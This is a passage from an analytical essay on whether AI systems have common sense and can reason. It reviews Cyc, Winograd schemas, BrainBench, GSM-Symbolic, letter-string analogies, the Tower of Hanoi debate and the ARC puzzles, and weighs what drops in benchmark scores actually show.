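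*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments. Liu concludes that this never happened and that the project failed.

In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written for the US defence research agency DARPA, Gunning (2018) mainly blames the brittleness of symbolic logic. Cyc's sharply bounded concepts never quite matched human concepts or questions in ordinary English, and its users had to adapt its general knowledge to each new application.

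LLMs get much of the same knowledge from text, without anyone writing it down as rules, but early ones did not connect the facts well. When Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT about *Romeo and Juliet*, it answered that Romeo kills himself at the end. They then asked whether he dies during the play, and it answered that there was no way to know.

### Having facts and using them

Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, think researchers spent too much effort collecting facts. They define common sense as the ability to "make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in pursuing practical goals. When somebody tells a friend to use a little common sense, the friend presumably knows the relevant facts already but has failed to act on them.

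In their account, people spend most of the day in routines that need little thought, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work. They use common sense when something unusual interrupts the routine, drawing on past experience to find a quick, plausible explanation or next step. They turn to slower analysis only if that fails. A driver who finds the usual road closed can turn round and try the next one without working out a whole new route.

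Brachman and Levesque complain that most AI systems for common sense are "fact calculators". A user supplies some facts, presses a button and gets conclusions that matter only to the user. The system has no goals of its own, so it never has to decide when to think about something or when to give up. This is a fair description of Cyc. It also raises a problem for testing, because nearly every test of common sense consists of questions that somebody else has already chosen as worth asking.

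### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque himself had proposed the best-known of these tests about ten years earlier. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history, and several of them helped to create it. The test takes its name from Terry Winograd, the author of SHRDLU, who used the first example in his 1972 thesis. The standard example is now this pair:

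- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

The trophy is what is too large, and the suitcase is what is too small, so "it" changes its meaning from one sentence to the other. The two sentences have identical grammar, so grammar doesn't help. A reader seems to need to know that a thing fails to fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

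The pairing was meant to defeat statistical guessing. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun, or the noun that people write about more often, would give the same answer to both sentences and get one of them wrong. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program would score about 50%, while people score around 95%.

The changed word must not give the answer away either. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racing car overtaking a school bus because it was going so fast is also unsuitable, because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Sentences that met all the conditions were hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three pairs an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences.

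Some of the test sentences still contained giveaways. In one pair, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one sentence and removed in the other. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so a program could choose correctly without understanding the accident. Other researchers found this kind of flaw in 37 of the 273 sentences.

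### How the test fell

The only competition was held in 2016. Six systems attempted a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems, taken mostly from books, and the best answered 58% correctly. In May 2019, Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the standard collection with a language model trained on a large amount of text. By November, another team had reached 90.1%.

That team, Sakaguchi and colleagues, had been building a harder version called *WinoGrande*. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems, then used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the collection and had them guess the answers to the rest from these numbers. The researchers dropped problems that most classifiers guessed correctly, since these probably contained giveaways. About 12,000 problems remained. People scored 94% on the new test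 and the best model scored 79.1%, but models came close to human scores within about two years. Kocijan and colleagues add that many of the workers' problems were flawed and broke Levesque's rules.

Elazar and colleagues argued in *Back to Square One* (2021) that much of the progress on Winograd schemas was not progress in common sense. They proposed giving credit only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right. A model that gets a fraction *a* of single sentences right can get anywhere from 2*a* − 1 to *a* of the pairs right. A score of 90% on single sentences guarantees at least 80% on pairs, but a score of 60% guarantees only 20%. A program that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences gets 50% of the sentences right and none of the pairs. Scores fell under paired scoring, and when the researchers also removed the special training on similar problems, popular language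 models did no better than chance.

Their criticism mostly concerned models trained for this task, as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without such training, but its developers later found 132 of the schemas in its training data, though in a different format. GPT-3 did only slightly worse on the sentences that showed no overlap, so the overlap probably explains little of its score.

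Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to mark but did not measure common sense adequately. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to interpret the trophy sentence because people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow task. Another researcher predicted that a smart graduate student could solve it. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

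Kocijan and colleagues are right about method, but their point cannot show that models had no common sense. They based that claim mainly on the nonsensical answers that language models were still giving to ordinary questions in 2022. Later models give far fewer such answers.

Most other tests of common sense have problems too. In *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), Davis counted 139 of them, 102 of which used text. He found that they were often flawed and that many aspects of common sense had no test, so nobody could reliably say how much common sense AI systems had. Online workers write many of the questions quickly, and some of the questions have no right answer or more than one, so a model that gets every good question right will still lose marks. A model trained on similar questions may also learn to reproduce the workers' mistakes.

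### Questions built to mislead

Recent tests use questions that people find easy but models get wrong. One widely shared example is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The company Opper AI asked 53 models, and most recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Opper also asked 10,000 people online, and only about seven in ten said to drive.

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, extended the idea to 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a particular mistake. One person needs to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. Another has lost their internet connection and asks whether to search online for a solution or call the provider. Tang gave the questions to eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026, several times each. These are four of the results:

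| Model | Answers right | Questions right every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |

The models did worst on questions like the one about the rental car and on questions about what someone can see from a particular place, averaging 40% on each. Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average score by only 2.6 points, so English phrasing was not the main cause of their errors.

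Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not test any people on them. This is doubtful for some categories. One uses misconceptions about physics that many people hold. Another involves exponential growth, as in the puzzle about lily pads that double in area every day and cover a lake on the 48th day. Many people say the lake was half covered on the 24th day rather than the 47th. The models averaged 95% in that category, so they may well be better at it than people.

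The detailed results also need caution. Tang reports asking each question ten times, but the totals add up to 300 answers per model, which implies that each question was asked only three times. At that rate, a category of five questions has just 15 answers per model. Tang found that extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before answering, raised scores by about three points overall but lowered them by 20 or more in some categories. A 20-point drop in a category is a difference of three answers, which could all come from one question.

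SimpleBench, which the team behind the YouTube channel AI Explained published in 2024, did test people. In one question, someone puts ice cubes into a pan that is frying an egg. The question includes numbers that make it look like an averaging problem, then asks how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is none, because they melt. Nine people averaged 83.7% on the test, while the best model when the test was released scored about 42%. By late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%. Nine people are too few for a precise baseline, but most of the gap closed in little more than a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since Tang ran BrainBench, so its scores describe the models available in early 2026.

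### Impossible events on video

Text may be a poor way to test common sense about objects, since infants have some before they can talk. Gunning describes how psychologists measure it by showing infants an ordinary event and an impossible one, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and seeing which surprises them. Infants expect objects to hold together, to move along continuous paths and to start moving only when something touches them. Lake and colleagues considered this intuitive physics essential to human learning.

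Researchers can test a video model in much the same way. The model predicts what comes next, and researchers treat its prediction error as a measure of surprise. It passes if its error is larger for the impossible video than for a matching possible one. As with Winograd schemas, the pairing is important, because a model whose error is simply higher for cluttered scenes will have similar errors on both videos.

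In 2025, Garrido, LeCun and colleagues reported that a model trained on natural video by LeCun's method could usually tell possible events from impossible ones in an established set of simple scenes. Models that predict pixels, and LLMs that accept video, were closer to chance. *IntPhys 2*, a harder test that Meta released the same year, uses more complex scenes to test models on the principles that objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and don't pass through one another. On this test, however, most models, including the best available at the time, scored around the 50% expected from guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

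This gap is much wider than any on the written tests, and it concerns something people learn very early. It suggests that a model can answer written questions about falling cups well and still fail to detect an impossible event on a screen. The gap may not be permanent, because the success on simpler scenes came from a change in training, without anyone programming in rules about objects.

### How much common sense people share

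Gunning assumed that nearly everyone shares the same basic background knowledge and that machines lack it. Whiting and Watts (2024) tested the first assumption in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. They had 2,046 people each judge some of 4,407 claims, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. A claim counted as more commonsensical the more people agreed about it and the better they predicted that agreement.

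Plainly worded factual claims about the physical world scored highest. People who were good at reading others' feelings tended to have more common sense by this measure, but age and gender made little difference. Whiting and Watts also looked for sets of claims that whole groups of people shared, and found that only a small share of people agreed on more than a small share of the claims.

The result depends on which claims they chose, and more claims like "dropped cups fall" would have produced more agreement. It still weakens the idea that everyone shares one large body of common sense. That idea is most accurate for facts about objects, and much less so for social questions and opinions. One Winograd schema assumes that people ought to be grateful to whoever paid their college fees, and Kocijan and colleagues admit that it might not work in countries where college is almost free. When a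 model fails a question like that, its answer may only reflect a different opinion from the question writer's.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) later scored LLMs on the same claims, treating each model as another participant. Most models scored below the median person, but many still scored above a large number of people, which would be odd if all people had common sense and no machines did.

### A missing faculty or a habit

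Tang attributes the BrainBench failures to models giving the answer that is usually right for similar-sounding questions. When a place is close, the sensible advice is nearly always to walk. GPT-4o got every question in the rental-car category wrong, whereas random guessing between the two options would have got about half right, so it was probably following a rule consistently.

A model that did not know a car must be at the car wash to be washed would also recommend walking, though. Tang says that models know this and fail to apply it, but does not report asking them directly. One way to check is to ask a model whether a car has to be present for someone to wash it. If it answers yes and still recommends walking, it has the knowledge but did not use it.

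People do this too. When psychologists asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answered two, although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes that these people are unable to read. The question is so similar to a familiar one that they answer the familiar one instead.

The obvious answer to every BrainBench question is wrong, so a model that had learned to avoid obvious answers could score well without reasoning about cars. Levesque's pairs would solve this problem. A test could ask about returning a rental car across the street and also about returning only its key. A model that recommended driving in both cases would have replaced the habit of giving the obvious answer with a habit of avoiding it.

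On Brachman and Levesque's definition, a person or model that knows the relevant fact but doesn't use it when it matters has failed to use common sense, even if the failure is a habit. But calling the failures a habit does make the shortfall look like one of degree, since later models have the habit less. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o. All eight models got three BrainBench questions wrong every time and ten others right every time, and at least one category contains questions of both sorts. If the models lacked whatever that category requires, they should have had trouble with all of its questions.

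## Reasoning or recall in altered versions of familiar problems

A model that recommends walking across the street to return a rental car has probably answered a more familiar question than the one it was asked. Researchers use this weakness to test reasoning. They take a problem that models solve well and change it so that the same method gives a different answer. A model that has learned the method should do about as well as before, while one that recalls answers to similar problems should do worse.

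The best-known results come from 2023 and 2024 models that developers have since replaced several times, so the results do not describe today's systems. But people still cite them as evidence that LLMs cannot reason, and the question of what a drop in accuracy proves applies to any model.

### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues call their altered problems counterfactual tasks. They write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the particular problem and w is the "world", meaning the assumptions people normally take for granted. Their counterfactual tasks change w, whereas an ordinary test only tries new values of x.

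In arithmetic, w includes the number base. Addition in base 9 follows the procedure children learn at school, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten, because there is no digit 9. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, and the answer is 100.

GPT-4, working step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It might simply have misunderstood the instruction, so the researchers also asked it which number comes next in base 9 (after 18, for example, comes 20). It got 90% of these right. They checked the other tasks in a similar way. These are four of GPT-4's results:

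| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program returns | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |

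GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. A general procedure for addition would not depend on how often a base appears in text, so Wu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 relied partly on memory.

GPT-4 cannot have relied on memory alone, however. The researchers used sums whose answers differ between base 9 and base 10, so a model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would have scored about zero. Anthropic's Claude of the time scored 0.9%. GPT-4's score also rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. There are 5,184 ways to pair two-digit numbers in base 9, so the examples could not have supplied the answers. GPT-4 evidently had a procedure for carrying in other bases but used it unreliably. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

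The chess results support the critics better. GPT-4 scored 53.6%, and guessing would have scored 50%, which suggests that it could hardly judge openings at all once pieces had been swapped, although it always correctly identified where the swapped pieces stood.

Some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and Wu and colleagues accept that there may be no objective way to equalize difficulty. They expected that people would also do worse when rushed but would manage with enough time, though they did not test any people.

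### School problems with an irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each problem without changing the steps needed to solve it.

Most of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, perhaps because their training data included the originals. But the strongest models' scores barely changed. GPT-4o's went from 95.0% to 94.9%. Many of the drops are hard to distinguish from chance, because the comparison rests on only 100 original problems. A model that gets half of such problems right on average can easily score five points above or below that on a set of 100. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically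 significant under their critics' assumptions.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test on 15 of the smaller models. One of the largest drops nearly disappeared. Google's Gemma-7b had originally fallen from 50.0% to 25.6%, but in the repeat it only fell from 48.0% to 47.7%. The original table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version exactly the same score on the altered problems, although they scored 50% and 33% on the unaltered ones, so somebody may have copied a figure into the wrong row. Other drops appeared again in the repeat, and the drop for Microsoft's Phi-2 grew from 12 points to 20.

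A second alteration lowered accuracy much more. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

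With clauses like this in every problem, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. The score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and the much smaller Phi-3-mini's fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Worked examples had helped GPT-4 a lot in base 9, but here they hardly helped some models, even when the examples were eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data.

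Part of the difficulty may come from a reasonable assumption that the details in a question matter. Numbers in school problems nearly always serve a purpose. In another of the altered problems, someone buys ten loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The plan does not change what the food cost, but people do not usually add an "if" to a question for no reason. Children make this assumption too. Around 1980, French researchers told primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils combined the numbers and gave an age. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test their problems on people, so how much human accuracy would drop is unknown.

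A newer experiment, described in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), separates the effect of the clause from the effect of a longer question by adding several kinds of text to a rebuilt version of the test. Filler without digits did not measurably lower scores. Filler that contained a number lowered scores by about 5 points when the models reasoned step by step, and numeric clauses that seemed relevant lowered them by about twice as much. These results support the original finding that models turn statements into operations too readily, though they do not show that models have no other way of solving a problem.

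Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer by adding relevant clauses. The score of one small Gemma model fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one more clause and to 41.8% with two. They took the accelerating decline as a sign of pattern-matching, since the number of steps grows only steadily. But the added clauses were not equally difficult. In their example about a phone call, the first adds another price band, and the second adds a discount that applies only if the bill exceeds $10. o1-preview did not show this decline, scoring 95.4% with one more clause and 94.0% with two, though an irrelevant clause could still mislead it.

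### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string puzzles to study how people make analogies. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, moving the last letter one place along the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved most types of these puzzles better than the average student in their study. Holyoak had earlier argued, with Penn and Povinelli, that humans are the only animals that reason well about relations between relations, and he was now defending a machine's ability to make analogies.

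Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suspected that the models depended on the familiar alphabet. They printed a new alphabet above each puzzle, with 2 to 20 letters out of place or with symbols instead of letters. If *b* and *u* have swapped places, for example, the first four letters are *aucd*. They gave the puzzles to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

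On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets and did about equally well on each. GPT-4 averaged 45.2%, and its accuracy fell sharply as the alphabet became stranger. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) found a similar contrast. Adults and children did about as well with Greek letters and symbols as with the Latin alphabet, while every model did worse with Greek letters and worse again with symbols, including GPT-4o, which had matched adults on the Latin alphabet. People had not memorized the symbol lists either, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the models' difficulty.

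Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed that the models' errors came from an inability to count, not from a failure to recognize the analogy. To find the letter two places after *k* in a shuffled alphabet, a solver must locate *k* and count along the list, and LLMs were known to be bad at counting. Webb and colleagues therefore let GPT-4 write and run code. It used the code to look up the letters' positions and then did about as well as people. Of its remaining errors, 46% followed some other valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in an earlier experiment by Lewis and Mitchell.

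Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version that could count with code could also reason at length first. Its improvement may have come from either the counting or the reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell had already asked the models to name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet, and the models usually could. They had trouble partly because they had to use that skill as one step of a larger problem.

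Even so, Webb and colleagues have a good argument that the result doesn't show GPT-4 was unable to reason by analogy. The code gave it the positions of the letters but not the rule connecting the strings, and a system with no grasp of the rule would have gained little from accurate positions.

### When people do worse too

A drop in accuracy on altered problems shows an absence of reasoning only if a reasoner's accuracy would not have dropped. Experiments that tested people let us check this assumption, and it holds only some of the time.

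It held for the simple letter strings and for digit matrices, in which the solver works out the pattern in a grid of numbers and fills in the missing one. GPT-4 beat people at the standard version, with 81.0% against 71.5%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell away from its usual corner, people scored 77.1% and GPT-4 fell to 47.7%. GPT-4 could identify the empty cell in all nine positions when asked, so it had not misunderstood the layout. A solver that knows how the rows and columns work should do about as well whichever cell is empty. The drop is good evidence that GPT-4's high score came from something narrower than the ability the matrices were meant to measure.

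But replacing the digits with symbols barely affected either GPT-4 or people. People's scores also fell on harder letter-string puzzles, averaging only 35.8% when the solution also required one further generalization, such as applying a change in single letters to pairs of letters. On these puzzles, they did much worse with symbols than with letters. Concluding from GPT-4's drop that it could not reason would imply that these people could not reason either.

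Comparing the size of the drops gives a fairer conclusion. People's accuracy fell less than GPT-4's on the simple tasks, so their method was more general. But random choice would get the last letter of a simple puzzle right only about 4% of the time, so a model that still solves nearly half of these puzzles has learned more than a list of answers. Tests such as GSM-Symbolic measured only models, and a drop of 15 or 30 points is hard to interpret without knowing whether people would drop by 2 points or 20.

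Correct answers can also mislead, because a model may reach them without finding the intended rule. On a set of ARC-style puzzles, OpenAI's o3 based about 27% of its correct answers on rules that were wrong or that the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025).

### A thousand moves without a mistake

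In June 2025, an Apple team that included several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They made puzzles longer instead of changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the other puzzles, models had to swap two rows of checkers, rearrange stacks of blocks, or ferry people across a river under restrictions on who could be together. A program checked every move.

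The team compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used less text. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. The team concluded that reasoning models only delay a fundamental limitation.

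The Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and ten disks take 1,023. By the formula LeCun applied to tokens, a model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has a 0.999^1,023, or about 36%, chance of getting them all right.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
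| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right therefore goes from usually solving five disks to practically never solving ten, although its ability to choose the next move has not changed. A collapse in the score for whole puzzles shows that the models were less reliable than the task required, but not that their reasoning collapsed. If the formula is right, a model that solved ten disks less than 5% of the time must have made errors on more than 0.3% of its moves, whereas an ordinary computer program following the same procedure makes none. The models' failure to benefit from being given the procedure also fits this explanation, because they lacked accuracy in carrying it out.

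As with tokens, the formula doesn't account for recovery from mistakes. People would also make mistakes over 1,023 moves, but they would probably notice an illegal position and go back.

The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came from Alex Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. This objection holds for very tall towers. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at around ten tokens per move, and the Apple team allowed 64,000. But ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit does not explain failures there.

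Lawsen also reported that models could solve the 15-disk puzzle if he let them write a short program that prints the moves. The models then do not have to execute every move perfectly, but their success is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise. A model could have recalled it from its training data, and the altered problems in this section were designed to prevent such recall.

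*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also objected that some of the river crossings were impossible. Six or more pairs of people cannot cross in a three-person boat without breaking the rules, and the checking program counted every attempt as a failure. Those cases should not have been in the test. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the reasoning models, already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. Occasional errors cannot explain that failure, because a model that got each move right 99% of the time would complete all 11 about 90% of the time.

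The difference is probably that the Tower of Hanoi needs no search. A simple rule gives every move, however tall the tower. A river crossing has no such rule, so the solver has to foresee which moves lead to a dead end. Lawsen was therefore right that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, but this supports the critics as much as the models' defenders, because failing a short puzzle that requires planning is better evidence of weak reasoning than failing a long one that only requires repeating a simple rule.

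### Failures that more scale may not repair

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys several hundred papers. Most of the research it cites used models from 2023 to 2025, so it does not prove that the leading models of late 2026 still have the same failures. But some of the failures arise from how developers train LLMs, which makes them more relevant to claims about a difference in kind than a wrong answer to a problem about kiwis.

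The clearest example is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned during training that A is B often cannot give A when asked about B. Training to predict the next word strengthens the association from the start of a sentence to its end, but not the reverse. The survey cites an argument that scale alone cannot solve this, because many facts appear only rarely in text and so may never appear in both orders.

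Taken strictly, this limit would be a difference in kind, but it comes from a training method rather than from neural networks in general. BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in gaps using the words on both sides, does not have the problem. Developers can also reduce it by training on reversed versions of the same sentences. LLMs can usually reverse the relation when both names are in the prompt, so the failure is mostly one of recall. People have a mild version of the same problem. For example, they find the alphabet harder to recite backwards than forwards.

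Research in the survey found that LLMs multiplying without tools could, strangely, often get the first digit of the answer right while failing on the last. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied, so 4,837 × 2,916 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42, whereas the first digit depends on nearly all the digits. A person using the school method would find the last digit first. The models seem to have been estimating the size of the answer, a sensible thing to learn from text, rather than multiplying.

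Song and colleagues also report that models may recall two facts separately but fail to combine them, and may solve two mathematics problems separately but fail when one requires the answer to the other. Writing out the intermediate steps helps. Counting remained difficult even for some reasoning models. Song and colleagues attribute this partly to how LLMs divide text into tokens, since a model that receives a word as one token has no direct access to its letters.

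They call many of these failures fundamental, meaning that the failures arise from the design of LLMs and affect many tasks. The claim is narrower than it sounds, because none of the remedies they list requires a different sort of machine. Most change the training data, let the model write down its steps or give it a tool. The remedies often work only for the failure they target, though, so Marcus could still be right that new errors will keep appearing elsewhere.

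### Problems that nobody could have memorized

Another way to rule out recall is to set new problems instead of altering old ones. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so their solutions could not have been in the training data. The competition's coordinators marked Google's answers. OpenAI reported its own score, based on marking by former medallists it had recruited, but published the proofs so that others could check them.

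Olympiad problems still resemble earlier olympiad problems, and their authors know a solution exists. Open research problems are a stronger test because there is no solution to recall. An early example came in May 2025 from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which LLMs propose changes to computer programs and an automatic checker keeps the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where repeated use of a famous method from 1969 takes 49. Anyone can check this result without trusting Google by multiplying out the formulas.

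Such a discovery rules out the simplest version of the claim that LLMs only repeat what they have read. It does not show that an LLM reasoned its way to the answer as a mathematician would, since AlphaEvolve tried a great many candidates and the checker discarded the bad ones. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a program can test a formula. A model has no similar check when it must decide whether a small kiwi still counts in a word problem.

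## Learning unfamiliar tasks and the ARC tests

A model that solves a new olympiad problem has usually practiced on many older ones. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such practice makes skill a poor measure of intelligence. A system with unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge from its designers, can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still generalize very little. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

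### Efficiency instead of skill

Chollet's full definition is long and technical, but the core of it is a ratio:

intelligence ≈ average of GD / (P + E), over many tasks

GD is a task's generalization difficulty, or how far the test situations differ from those the learner has prepared for. P is the relevant knowledge the learner starts with, and E is the relevant information it gets from experience. The full version measures these quantities by the length of computer programs, much as Legg and Hutter measured the complexity of environments.

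Suppose two learners become equally good at an unfamiliar card game whose difficulty is 60 on some scale. Both start with prior knowledge worth 10. The first needs experience worth 20, which gives 60/(10 + 20), or 2. The second needs experience worth 590, which gives 60/(10 + 590), or 0.1. They would score the same on a test of how well they play, but the first scores 20 times higher on Chollet's measure. A program written with the right play for every possible hand would score zero on Chollet's measure, because no hand would be new to it. Legg and Hutter's measure counts only the rewards an agent collects, so built-in knowledge does not lower the score.

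A ratio can take any value, so the definition does not itself support a difference in kind. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts Chollet's definition and concludes that general intelligence is a scale, not a property that a system either has or lacks. But the ratio can still help in looking for a difference in kind, because extra training data adds to a system's experience as well as its skill. If a system improves only because its training covers more cases, it will stay bad at unfamiliar tasks however much data it gets, which would suggest a difference in kind. If it also learns unfamiliar tasks faster, the difference looks like one of degree.

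Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with nearly the same title as his paper, grants that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. For example, most people would call a retired judge with excellent judgement intelligent, even if she no longer picked up new skills quickly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that, in practice, a definition tied to one type of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that type of puzzle.

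### Grids with an unstated rule

The puzzles come from Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. In one puzzle of this sort, the input contains several shapes, and the output leaves out the top and bottom ones. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver gets two attempts.

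Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing the solution to one should not help with the next. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that things can be inside or outside other things, and that small collections can be counted. Children typically have this knowledge by age four. This restriction is meant to keep prior knowledge from deciding the result, since every human solver has the required knowledge and a machine gains little from knowing more.

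ARC Prize publishes some puzzles and hides others. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which could leak because these models run on their developers' computers. It keeps a fully private set for its competitions. In 2025 it introduced ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules, often with several steps. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the original test and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

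ARC Prize describes the puzzles as easy for people, which is true only in the sense that someone can solve each one, though a typical person cannot solve them all. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%, but a larger study found an average of 64% on a public set that was somewhat easier. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved.

### What raised the scores

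The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next few years, as developers trained LLMs on more text, the models became much better at almost everything else but improved little at ARC. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), LLMs that answer without adapting during the test still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

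Two methods that adapt during the test raised scores sharply in 2024. In test-time training, a network trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before answering. This method reached 53.5% in that year's competition. Then a preview version of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, scored 76% on the semi-private set, and 88% when it could use more computation. Reasoning models have since scored higher than people on ARC-AGI-1.

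For several years the critics had good evidence that LLMs lacked an ability, since more of the same training did not supply it. But the training method was responsible for the lack, rather than neural networks as such, since the reasoning models that gained the ability are still LLMs.

Some very small networks have also done surprisingly well. *ARC Prize 2025* describes CompressARC, which has only 76,000 adjustable numbers. It trains from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes, using only that puzzle, and solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Its designers built in some useful assumptions about grids, but its experience is only a handful of examples. By Chollet's ratio, it could well be more efficient than an LLM that was trained on much of the internet and solves four times as many puzzles. A percentage score on ARC therefore does not measure intelligence as Chollet defines it.

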